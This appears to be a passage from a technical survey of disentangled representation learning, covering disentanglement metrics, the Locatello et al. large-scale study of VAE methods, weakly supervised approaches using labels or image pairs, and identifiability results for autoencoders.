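| (h + v, h − v) | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0 |
| (h, h + v) | 2 and 0.66 | 0 and 0.66 | 0.5 |
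| (4h + v, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 |

The first three results are what one would hope for. The last code gets a perfect score even though it packs both positions into one dimension, as a single number from 0 to 15. MIG checks that only one dimension encodes each factor, but not whether that dimension also encodes other factors. It would also penalise a model that stores orientation in two dimensions, as a sine and a cosine.

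DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, works in the other direction. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) learn to predict every factor from the code. The metric converts each dimension's contributions to these predictions into shares that add up to 1. The dimension's score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares, on a scale where an even split has entropy 1. With two factors, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.53, and equal shares give 0. The final score is an average that gives more weight to dimensions that contribute more to the predictions. If the trees relied equally on 4h + v for both positions, that code would score 0.

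The study used three more scores:

- Modularity measures whether each dimension has mutual information with at most one factor.
- SAP measures how much better the best dimension predicts a factor than the second-best dimension does.
- The interventional robustness score (IRS), which only the 2020 version includes, measures how little a dimension moves when somebody changes factors other than its own.

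### The design of the study

Locatello and colleagues programmed all the methods and scores from scratch and fixed the set-up in advance. They tested each of the six methods at six regularisation strengths (values for the weight or target in its penalty) and trained each combination with 50 random seeds, giving 6 × 6 × 50 = 1,800 models per data set.

| Method | What the penalty acts on | Strengths tested |
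|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | The whole KL term | β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | Distance of the KL term from the target C | Final C = 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | Total correlation, from a second network | γ = 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | Total correlation, from each batch | β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | Covariances of the means | λ = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | Covariances of the sampled codes | λ = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

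*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* covers about 12,600 models trained on seven data sets: dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and three harder versions of dSprites. One version has randomly coloured shapes, one has a background of noise, and one has a random patch of Munch's *The Scream* as the background. The 2020 journal version adds MPI3D, a set of real images of a robotic arm, which brings the total to about 14,400 models. Repeating all the experiments would take one graphics processor nearly three years.

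The models differed only in the penalty. They all used the same convolutional network (the standard type for images) with ten latent variables, and all trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 images.

### Uncorrelated samples, correlated means

The penalties mostly worked as intended. Locatello and colleagues drew codes for 10,000 images from each encoder, fitted a Gaussian to them and calculated its total correlation. The ordinary VAE had the highest total correlation on nearly every data set. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, total correlation fell steadily as regularisation became stronger.

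However, when Locatello and colleagues repeated the calculation with the encoder's means, which are used as the representation, the total correlation was higher for many models. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, it rose as the regularisation became stronger. DIP-VAE-I was the main exception, as expected, because it penalises the covariances of the means directly.

For example, suppose that the means of two latent variables each have variance 0.1 across the data set, with a covariance of 0.09. Their correlation is 0.9. The encoder then adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each variable. This raises both variances to 1 but leaves the covariance at 0.09, so the correlation between the sampled codes is only 0.09. The total correlation is 0.83 for the means and 0.004 for the samples. A penalty on the samples' total correlation would therefore be close to zero, although anyone who used the means would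 find the two variables almost redundant.

### Method, strength and seed

The study found that none of the six methods designed to improve disentanglement was reliably better than the rest. Their scores overlapped heavily on each data set, although some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets. On Cars3D, a model with a lucky random seed and a poor regularisation strength often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good regularisation strength.

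Locatello and colleagues also used regressions to measure how much of the variation in scores each choice explained. The method alone explained 37% of the variance, on average over data sets and scores. The method and the regularisation strength together explained 59%. The other 41% was variation between models that differed only in their random seed.

These averages are for the seven data sets and six scores in the 2019 paper. Averaging the full breakdown in the journal version, which includes MPI3D and the IRS, gives about 43% and 64%. The individual figures vary widely. For MIG, the method alone explained 72% of the variance on SmallNORB but 10% on noisy dSprites. Method and strength together explained 29% on noisy dSprites.

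Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method matters less than the regularisation strength and the seed. The averages support this only if strength and seed are counted together, because the method accounts for 37% of the variance and strength adds 22 percentage points. These shares also depend on which strengths they tested. A wider range would include more bad settings, so strength would account for more of the variance. The seed's share is more troubling for users, who can read about methods and strengths but cannot know in advance which seed will turn out well.

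### Choosing a model without labels

When results vary this much, a user needs a way to pick out the good models. Locatello and colleagues first looked for a rule of thumb for choosing the regularisation strength. They compared the median score over 50 seeds at each setting and found no rule that worked across methods and data sets. Even if they had found one, it could not have identified which seeds gave good models.

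Next, they compared disentanglement scores with quantities that are available without labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation of the sampled codes. Some of these correlated with some scores on some data sets, but without a clear pattern. Higgins and colleagues had already warned that good reconstruction is a poor sign of disentanglement, since their entangled models often produced the sharpest images.

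The remaining idea was to find good settings on a data set with known factors, such as dSprites, and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, Locatello and colleagues picked a data set, a score and a seed at random and found the method and strength that scored best. They then drew a new seed and compared that setting with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the transferred setting did at least as well.

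| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Since ties count as successes, a useless rule would succeed at least 50% of the time. The 81.9% shows that settings matter, but achieving it requires labels for that same data set. On a new data set, the rule does little better than chance. The 2019 paper has slightly different figures (80.7% for the same score on the same data, 59.3% for the same score on other data, and 54.9% when both change), but the pattern is the same. Settings transferred well from dSprites to its coloured version, but those two data sets are nearly the same.

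### When the scores disagree

Switching to a different score on the same data set lowers the success rate from 81.9% to 62.1%, so the scores can't all be measuring the same thing. On dSprites and two of its variants, the scores rank the models in a similar order, except for Modularity and, to some extent, the IRS. The agreement is weaker on the other data sets.

Locatello and colleagues compared a FactorVAE model and a DIP-VAE-I model, both trained on 3D Shapes. When they varied one latent variable at a time and looked at the resulting images, the two models seemed about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE model's MIG was twice as high (0.66 versus 0.33), but its DCI disentanglement was lower (0.77 versus 0.94). Locatello and colleagues thought the DIP-VAE-I model might be the better one, because one of the FactorVAE model's variables also changed the object's shape slightly.

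The metrics disagree partly because they define disentanglement differently, as the code 4h + v illustrates. MIG and SAP penalise codes that spread one factor over several dimensions, while DCI disentanglement penalises codes that put several factors in one dimension.

The other part comes from how a score estimates the connection between factors and dimensions. For one model trained on 3D Shapes, object colour and object size appeared to be the most entangled factors when the estimate used decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour did when it used mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with both kinds of estimate. Repeated calculations of the scores gave similar rankings with 10,000 labelled examples, but much less stable ones with 100. The debate about scores continued after the study, for instance in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement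 Metrics* (2023).

### Do higher scores help with later tasks?

One of the main arguments for disentanglement was that it would let other programs learn from fewer examples. A program that has to recognise size should need fewer examples if one number in the code already holds the size. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest such task, predicting each true factor from the code. They trained logistic regression (a linear classifier) and gradient-boosted trees on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples.

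On dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on 3D Shapes, models with higher disentanglement scores also allowed more accurate predictions. The link was weaker or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D. Its cause was unclear even where it existed. Some of the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, and a code with more information would help with prediction however that information was arranged.

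Locatello and colleagues measured how efficiently a program learns from examples by dividing its accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. A program that gets 40% right after 100 examples and 80% after 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.5. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency. High efficiency can also be misleading. Some AnnealedVAE models trained on the *Scream* images had high efficiency only because their codes were so poor that 10,000 examples helped little more than 100.

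The one clear exception was 3D Shapes, where models with higher MIG or DCI disentanglement did make the trees more efficient. This fits how the two kinds of program work. Logistic regression can add dimensions together, so the code (h + v, h − v) is about as convenient for it as (h, v). A decision tree tests one dimension at a time, so it needs many tests to find h in the mixed code.

The negative result therefore comes from a task for which the arrangement of the code may not matter much, and from models that were often poorly disentangled. Locatello and colleagues point to other work in which disentanglement helped. In abstract visual reasoning, where a program has to work out how factors change across a sequence of images, it reduced the number of examples needed. In fair machine learning, it helped limit the influence of an unrecorded sensitive attribute.

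### How far the results reach

Most of the images were synthetic, and all the data sets had a small number of discrete factors that varied independently and uniformly. Real data rarely have these properties. This limitation probably strengthens the negative findings, since the methods were designed for independent factors and were unreliable even when the factors were independent.

The findings are weakened by the restriction to one network design, one batch size and ten latent variables. The study used batches of 64 images, whereas the original β-TCVAE experiments used 2,048 and the DIP-VAE experiments 400, although Chen and colleagues had found that small batches did little harm to β-TCVAE. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other regularization strengths. They chose not to add any after seeing the results, because that would have favoured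 the methods they adjusted. They also released their code and more than 10,000 of the trained models so that others could check the findings.

The data matter too, as expected from Theorem 1. Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAE on subsets of dSprites with fewer intermediate positions, sizes and angles, so that neighbouring images differed by more pixels. The disentanglement score fell as these steps grew. The smaller number of images does not by itself explain the drop, because a subset with about 55% of the images that kept the small steps still gave a disentangled code. β-VAE apparently relied on an unstated assumption that the data change smoothly, which holds for the full dSprites but may not hold for other datasets.

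The study did not rule out choosing models without labels. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention a stability heuristic, proposed by Duan and colleagues in 2019, that favours settings that give similar representations when the seed changes. It relies on good runs resembling one another more than bad runs do, which is again an assumption about the method and the data.

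## 2019 and 2020: what a few labels or paired examples add

Theorem 1 holds because the true factors and their completely entangled rival produce the same images equally often. A little extra information can distinguish them. In the worked rotation, a heart at (0.8, 0.5) has the rival coordinates (0.724, 0.724). If someone labels the image "0.8 across, 0.5 up", the label matches the true factors and contradicts the rival ones. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use such labels, because it applies only to methods that use x alone, and a label is an observation of z.

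Knowing how two images are related can also rule out rival factors, without any numerical labels. Suppose a method is given two images and the information that they differ in only one factor. If a heart moves sideways between them, its true vertical position stays the same but both of its rival coordinates change, so the rival factors don't fit this information.

The theorem does not apply to a method that uses labels, but a few labels still do not guarantee that the method finds the true factors. A sufficiently nonlinear code can match the true factors on 100 labelled images and mix them everywhere else. The method therefore still needs an inductive bias that helps it generalize from the labelled images to the rest, and only experiments can show how well that works.

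### Using labels to choose a model or to train one

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and 3D Shapes. They assumed that someone had labeled either 100 or 1,000 images with their factor values. A hundred labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. Since people label quickly and imprecisely, they also tried three kinds of degraded labels. Binned labels took at most five values per factor, noisy labels had a 10% chance of being random, and partial labels covered only two randomly chosen factors.

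The simplest use of labels is to choose among finished models. Locatello and colleagues trained β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I without labels, in groups of 36 models (six regularisation strengths with six seeds each). They then calculated MIG, DCI disentanglement or SAP on the labelled images and kept the highest-scoring model in each group. On dSprites, MIG and DCI disentanglement from 100 labels ranked the models much as most of the scores from 10,000 labels did, though Modularity was again an exception. SAP was less reliable because it trains a classifier for every factor, and 100 labels cannot cover the 183 types of car in Cars3D. Binning the labels helped SAP and did little harm to the other scores. Labelling only some of the factors did more harm, so Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

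This approach only works if one of the 36 models is good, so it still depends on the biases of the unsupervised methods. The alternative is to use the labels in training, by adding a term to the objective:

γ_sup · Σᵢ [zᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x)) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ(x)))].

Here zᵢ is the labelled value of factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rᵢ(x) is the encoder's mean for latent variable i. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term is averaged over the labelled images, and γ_sup sets its weight. It is largest when σ(rᵢ(x)) equals zᵢ. For a label of 0.8, a latent value of 1.39 gives −0.50 and a latent value of 0 gives −0.69. Because the term matches factor i to latent variable i, it also fixes the order of the latent variables, so the annotator's first factor goes into the first latent variable. Training used 90 of the 100 labels, and the other 10 were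 used to choose among 36 combinations of weights.

The table shows how often training with labels beat using them only to choose among models trained without labels. Each trial drew a data set and a test score at random. The first column of results gives the share of trials in which the best of all eight variants (four methods, each with two uses of the labels) was one trained with labels. The other two columns compare the two uses within each method, with MIG choosing the unsupervised model, and average the published rates over the four methods.

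| Labels | All eight variants, 100 labels | Same method, 100 labels | Same method, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% | 60% | 75% |
| Binned | 64.8% | 57% | 71% |
| Noisy | 67.5% | 57% | 69% |
| Partial | 50.0% | 41% | 60% |

Training with labels usually beats unsupervised training, but with 100 labels, how often it wins depends on how the unsupervised models were selected. When they were selected with SAP rather than MIG, training with 100 exact labels won 76% of the same-method comparisons. Some of the apparent benefit of training with labels therefore comes from comparing against models that were poorly selected with SAP. With 100 partial labels and MIG as the metric, leaving the labels out of training worked better. These win rates also count a narrow win as much as a large one.

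The unlabelled images also helped. On SmallNORB, an encoder trained only on the labelled images, with no decoder, did worse than the models trained on both labelled and unlabelled images.

The added term has its own inductive bias because it treats a factor's values as an ordered scale. Locatello and colleagues tested this by shuffling the values, so that size labels no longer ran from small to large. Models trained on 100 shuffled labels outperformed unsupervised models in only 30% to 40% of comparisons. The unsupervised models had been selected using exact labels and MIG, which does not depend on the order of the values.

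### What a label for one factor guarantees

Labelling every factor is often impossible, because annotators may not know them all. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what follows from unlimited extra information about only one factor. They split disentanglement into two properties. In a decoder that draws objects of varying size, shape and colour, for example, the first latent variable might be meant to control size.

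- **Consistency:** while the first latent variable stays fixed, the size stays fixed, whatever the other variables do.
- **Restrictiveness:** when only the first latent variable changes, nothing except the size changes.

The variable disentangles size if it has both properties. In symbols, consistency requires

E‖s₁(z₁, z_rest) − s₁(z₁, z′_rest)‖² = 0,

where s₁ is the size of the object drawn, and z_rest and z′_rest are two separate draws of the other latent variables for the same z₁. Restrictiveness uses the same formula with the roles exchanged: z₁ varies, the rest stays fixed, and shape and colour must not move.

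Labels for a factor guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness, which Shu and colleagues prove with a counterexample. An object has a hue, given as an angle on the colour wheel, and a position in a round frame, with every position equally likely. A model's first latent variable equals the hue, but its decoder also turns the object's position around the centre of the frame by the same angle. A quarter-turn of the colour wheel therefore moves an object from the right-hand edge to the top, so the variable is consistent with hue but not restricted to it. Even unlimited hue labels can't expose the fault because, as in the factor rotation problem, positions spread evenly over a disc stay evenly spread after any turn.

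Other kinds of information give different guarantees, provided that the model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of the images and the extra information.

| Information about one factor | Guarantee for that factor |
|---|---|
| Its value in each image | Consistency |
| Pairs of images in which only this factor is sure to match | Consistency |
| Pairs with a note of which image has the higher value | Consistency |
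| Pairs of images in which only this factor differs | Restrictiveness |

Shu and colleagues also give rules for combining guarantees. Consistency for {size, shape} and for {shape, colour} implies consistency for shape alone. Consistency for every factor separately implies full disentanglement. For example, if shape depends only on the shape variable and colour only on the colour variable, then the size variable can affect only size.

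In practice, models that scored well on one of the two properties usually scored well on the other. Shu and colleagues found this among 864 models trained on 3D Shapes, each with supervision aimed at only one property. The supervision didn't guarantee this, so they attribute it to the models' inductive bias. They suspect this pattern misled earlier researchers into thinking that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it. There were exceptions, however. In one of the models released after the 2019 study, a latent variable that determined the object's colour also changed its shape. In another, a variable changed only the object's colour, but that colour also depended on the other variables.

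### Pairs of images that differ in unknown ways

Each row of that table requires someone to know which factor the information describes. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement. In its model, the first image is generated from d randomly drawn factors, and the second from the same factors after k of them, chosen at random, are redrawn. The learning method receives both images but not which factors changed. Two frames from a film of a robot arm roughly fit this model, since a few joints will have moved and the rest of the scene will be the same.

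They proved that such pairs identify the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, under these assumptions:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and all have the same distribution.
- The function that turns factors into images is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The number k is known and is the same for every pair.
- For each factor, there is some chance that two random pairs have that factor, and no other, among the factors that both pairs leave unchanged.
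- The method has unlimited pairs and reproduces their distribution exactly.

The proof starts with pairs that all leave the same factors unchanged. For these pairs, exactly d − k dimensions of a valid code must stay fixed, which splits the code into a block for the unchanged factors and a block for the changed ones. The factors may still be mixed within each block. Pairs that keep other factors fixed split the dimensions differently, and the overlaps between blocks separate the factors. If some pairs keep size and shape fixed, and others keep shape and colour fixed, the dimension that stays fixed in both kinds of pair must encode shape.

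The fourth assumption ensures that these overlaps exist. If horizontal and vertical position always changed together, no pair would separate them, and the entangled code (h + v, h − v) would fit every pair. Taken literally, the assumption also excludes the case where every pair differs in just one of five factors, because any two such pairs have at least three unchanged factors in common. That case is harmless, since a factor that changes alone already has its own block.

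Some later work overlooks the condition. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) learns from pairs of trajectories of the same physical system, which share all of the system's factors and differ only in their starting conditions. It cites the 2020 theorem as showing that the factors are identifiable up to order and sign. But the same factors stay unchanged in every pair, so the theorem shows only that they can be separated from the starting conditions, not from one another. A rotated code for the factors would also stay constant within each pair.

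The practical method, Ada-GVAE, has to guess which dimensions a pair shares. For each latent variable, it calculates the KL divergence δᵢ between the encoder's clouds for the two images. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence,

τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ),

and treats every variable below the threshold as shared. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 5.1, the threshold is 2.6 and only the last variable counts as changed. The method averages the two clouds for each shared variable, and the decoder must rebuild both images from the result. Shared variables can then hold only one value for the two images, so any difference between the images has to go into the remaining variables.

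Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this guess correct for arbitrary data. The rule can miss small changes. If the third divergence were 2.0 because the object had turned slightly, the method would still average that change away. The method is also somewhat circular, because the guess is most accurate when the encoder already separates the factors.

Ada-GVAE worked better than one might expect. The table compares its median DCI disentanglement, when trained on pairs that differ in a random number of factors, with the medians for the six unsupervised methods.

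| Data set | Unsupervised methods, lowest to highest | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 7.4% to 30.4% | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB | 12.3% to 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 13.9% to 27.8% | 54.0% |
| 3D Shapes | 41.9% to 70.9% | 94.6% |
| MPI3D | 10.1% to 28.7% | 40.1% |

The gain on SmallNORB is negligible, and only on 3D Shapes is the result close to complete disentanglement. A variant that averages the clouds differently scored slightly below the best unsupervised method on dSprites and MPI3D. Still, pairs make it possible to recognise a good model without labels, which the unsupervised methods could not do. Locatello and colleagues chose their models by how well they rebuilt the pairs. Models that did this well also tended to support more accurate predictions, including on test images with features, such as object colours, that were missing from the training labels.

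Results were best when only one factor changed per pair and approached those of an ordinary β-VAE as more factors changed. Specifying a changed factor for an older method helped when no other factor had changed, but hurt when others had. All the pairs came from data sets with known factors, and the redrawn factors took random new values. Neighbouring frames of a real film would often differ by much less, which makes it harder to infer which factors changed.

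### Time order and other auxiliary variables

Knowing when each observation was made can also help recover the factors, without comparing individual images. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that each observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a time index or a class label. The factors must be independent of one another for any given value of u, but their distributions must change with u.

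Two Gaussian sources show why this works. During one stretch of a recording, both have variance 1, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives two signals that are also independent with variance 1. During another stretch, the first source is louder and has variance 4. The rotated signals now both have variance 2.5 and covariance 1.5, a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who requires independence in both stretches can therefore reject the rotation. If only the means of the sources had changed, the rotated signals would have stayed independent, and the analyst could not have rejected the rotation. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that mixtures remain possible for Gaussian factors when only their means vary.

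In the general case, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. The mixing function can be any injective function that meets mild smoothness conditions, and the observations may contain independent noise. The auxiliary variable must take enough values, and these must affect the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. Five Gaussian factors with changing means and variances need at least 11 values. A label that records only whether a dSprites image shows a heart would not separate horizontal from vertical position, because the positions have the same distribution for every shape. They originally extended the result to discrete observations but withdrew that part after finding an error in the proof.

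They tested the method on five artificial sources in 40 time segments. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each learned variable with a true source and averages the correlations. The new model scored above 95%, whereas a VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources.

### Tests where the assumptions are in doubt

Artificial sources satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a physical test for causal representation learning, which allows factors to influence one another. A camera photographs a lamp through two rotating polarising filters. The five factors are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the two filter angles, and a supervised model can recover all of them from the photographs.

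One method they tested learns from interventions, in which the experimenter shifts one factor at a time. It reached an MCC of 0.891 on noise-free simulated images but only 0.285 on the real photographs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the lamp and the camera. Another method learns from several simultaneous measurements of the same scene. It failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one input was a sensor reading that tracked one of the angles almost perfectly.

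*CausalVerse* (2025) found a similar gap in realistic simulations that did not satisfy the methods' assumptions. One method's learned code explained 91% of the variance in the factors but mixed them together, so its MCC averaged 0.58, against 0.99 for a supervised model. The size of such gaps is uncertain, because *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every identifiability metric it examined fails in at least one common setting.

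According to *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), proofs that interventions recover single factors in the general nonlinear setting require pairs of interventions, each of which changes exactly one factor and cuts it off from its causes. The paper relaxes these conditions but guarantees only that blocks of factors are separated from one another.

### Which factors the extra information picks out

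When several sets of factors fit the data equally well, labels make the method favour the set the annotator used, whether or not it matches the program's factors. If somebody labels dSprites hearts with suitably rescaled values of h + v and h − v, the added training term rewards the entangled code B.

This can be what the user wants. Chen and Batmanghelich (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, wanted to relate chest scans to the severity of a chronic lung disease. Doctors judge severity by combining two or three measurements of breathing, and it isn't obvious how to express it as a single number. Chen and Batmanghelich therefore used these measurements to calculate how similar pairs of patients were, and reserved some of the model's latent variables for explaining the similarities. Severity is a clinical summary, and the lungs need not contain a separate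 mechanism that corresponds to it. If the similarities had come from lung volume, the same latent variables would have encoded lung volume.

When a method learns from pairs of images, the factors it learns depend on the process that made the two images differ. For the 3-D printer whose motors each move the head diagonally, a method given photographs taken before and after one motor runs would learn the motor positions. If the printer's controller instead coordinated both motors to move the head along one axis at a time, the method would learn horizontal and vertical position from photographs of the same machine.

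## Why autoencoders often succeed anyway, and when success can be proved

It isn't obvious why a VAE trained without labels or pairs would line up its latent variables with the true factors. Rotating the codes leaves the probability of the data unchanged if the decoder undoes the rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that the evidence lower bound is then unchanged too. But a rotated code usually mixes the factors, so an objective that is unchanged by rotation can't explain why β-VAEs often separate size from position on dSprites.

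### How the encoder's noise picks the axes

Rolínek and colleagues attribute VAEs' success at disentangling to a shortcut in how programmers implement them. The encoder returns one mean and one spread for each latent variable, so its noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. This means its cloud of codes can be longer along one axis than another but can't be stretched diagonally. The proof about rotation doesn't apply because it requires an encoder that can rotate its clouds along with the codes. Designers probably chose diagonal noise because it is easy to compute, which explains the "by accident" in the paper's title.

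A trained VAE typically uses some latent variables precisely and fills the others with noise that the decoder ignores. For a precise variable, the variance σ² is tiny, so the noise affects the KL penalty almost entirely through the term −½ ln σ². On dSprites with ten latent variables, this approximation stayed within 3% of the true KL term for the last 90.6% of training. If the penalty is held constant, the product of the variances must therefore stay constant too, so the encoder can store one variable more precisely only if it stores another less precisely.

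The noise also spoils the reconstruction. Column j of the decoder's Jacobian, cⱼ, lists how much each pixel changes when latent variable j changes slightly. For small noise, the expected squared error that it adds to the image is

‖c₁‖²σ₁² + … + ‖c_d‖²σ_d²,

where ‖cⱼ‖ is the length of the column. If the product of the variances is fixed, this sum is smallest when all its terms are equal, and the minimum depends only on the product of the column lengths.

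Suppose that two factors, a and b, have effects on the image of length 3 and 1 respectively, and that these effects are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding the results gives zero. The product of the two noise variances is fixed at 0.0001.

| Code | Squared column lengths | Best noise variances | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 9 and 1 | 0.0033 and 0.03 | 0.06 |
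| The same code rotated by 45° | 5 and 5 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.10 |

The correct code has a lower loss, as Burgess and colleagues had suspected, because the encoder can give more precision to *a*, where noise harms the reconstruction most.

The same holds in general. A rotation changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume of the slanted box they span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal. The noise therefore pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns. Rolínek and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem in which only the noise levels and the rotation at each data point may vary. Every local minimum of that problem is global and has orthogonal columns at every data point. Because the theorem isolates one part of the objective and replaces the error by its logarithm, it shows that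 training favours orthogonal columns but doesn't guarantee that training ends with them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) determines its axes in much the same way. The first axis is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA but can use any axes within it. A VAE's diagonal noise determines particular axes, and in a nonlinear VAE it does this separately around each image.

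If two columns have the same length, however, rotating them doesn't change the error. Horizontal and vertical position, the weak point of the earlier argument from Burgess and colleagues, look like such a case, since a small move in either direction changes the image about equally. But the Gaussian prior can make their column lengths differ. The correct code stores each position as Φ⁻¹(position), so a given step in the code moves the heart less near the edge of the frame. At (0.5, 0.9), the column lengths are in the ratio 0.40 to 0.18, and by the formula above, a code rotated by 45 degrees has about 36% more error than the correct code for the same noise budget. In the centre of the frame, the two codes have the same error.

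### What happens without diagonal noise

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could stretch its clouds in any direction. The table gives their results on dSprites, with a disentanglement score adapted from MIG and a measure of how far the decoder's columns are from orthogonal.

| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
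| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with unrestricted noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

With unrestricted noise, the β-VAE was hardly better than an autoencoder with no noise or prior. Among β-VAEs that differed in their random seed and length of training, those whose decoders were closer to orthogonal also tended to score higher.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a similar test in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They gave the encoder of a β-VAE a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can turn simple noise into noise with almost any distribution. This should let the codes match the factorised prior more closely, so if independence produced disentanglement, the scores should have risen. Instead, average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes.

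Both experiments support the account based on noise, but the β-VAE is still unreliable. Its score was 0.33, far from 1, and it varied by about 0.15 between runs.

### The same factors in slightly different images

If VAEs look for the local principal components of the images, they can only find the true factors where the two coincide. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether this coincidence explains the good results on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They left every factor in place and changed the images just enough to favour other axes:

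1. They trained β-VAEs from several random seeds and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled one.
2. They froze both encoders and kept feeding them the original images, so the codes stayed the same. The two decoders learned to rebuild the altered images from these codes.
3. A further network received the true factor values and produced a small change to add to each image. Training rewarded it for making the images easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one.
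4. They applied these changes to the whole data set and trained new models from scratch.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites, where black is 0 and white is 1, or by more than 0.175 in 3D Shapes. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows average MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
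|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, all four VAEs lost more than half of their score on the altered images, while random noise did not lower their scores. The evidence from dSprites is weaker because noise alone also lowered the scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the designed changes did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides factors that have little effect on the pixels, such as orientation.

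PCL (permutation-contrastive learning) performs nonlinear ICA by training a classifier rather than a VAE. Its scores did not fall, so the altered images must still contain the information needed to separate the factors. PCL isn't strictly unsupervised, because it uses the order of images in time. But SlowVAE also uses time order, through a prior under which few factors are likely to change between frames, and it still lost most of its score on 3D Shapes. Time order alone therefore doesn't explain why PCL was unaffected.

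Retuning the VAEs did not help much. Very strong regularisation raised some scores, but only once the models had started switching off latent variables they needed.

Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design these artificial changes to the images, and optimised them to mislead a VAE. Their experiment shows that the benchmark scores depend on a particular match between method and data. They leave open how often photographs or medical scans have the same property.

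### Recovery when equal steps have equal effects

A tendency of training can become a guarantee if we assume enough about how the factors produce the images. One strong assumption is local isometry, which Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, write as

J(z)ᵀJ(z) = I,

where J is the Jacobian of the function that turns factors into images. All its columns have length 1 and are at right angles. A small step in the factors then changes the image by the same amount, whatever its direction and starting point.

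This excludes the completely entangled rivals of Theorem 1. In the worked rotation, the same move of the heart changed the rival coordinates far less near the edge of the frame than in the middle. More generally, if two codes for the same images are both locally isometric, the function that translates one into the other preserves all small distances, so it can only be a rotation or reflection, plus a shift. Linear ICA can then find the right rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian.

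Horan and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The isometry condition must hold for some linear mixture of suitably rescaled factors, but need not hold for the factors themselves. The theorem assumes unlimited images and a connected set of possible factor values.

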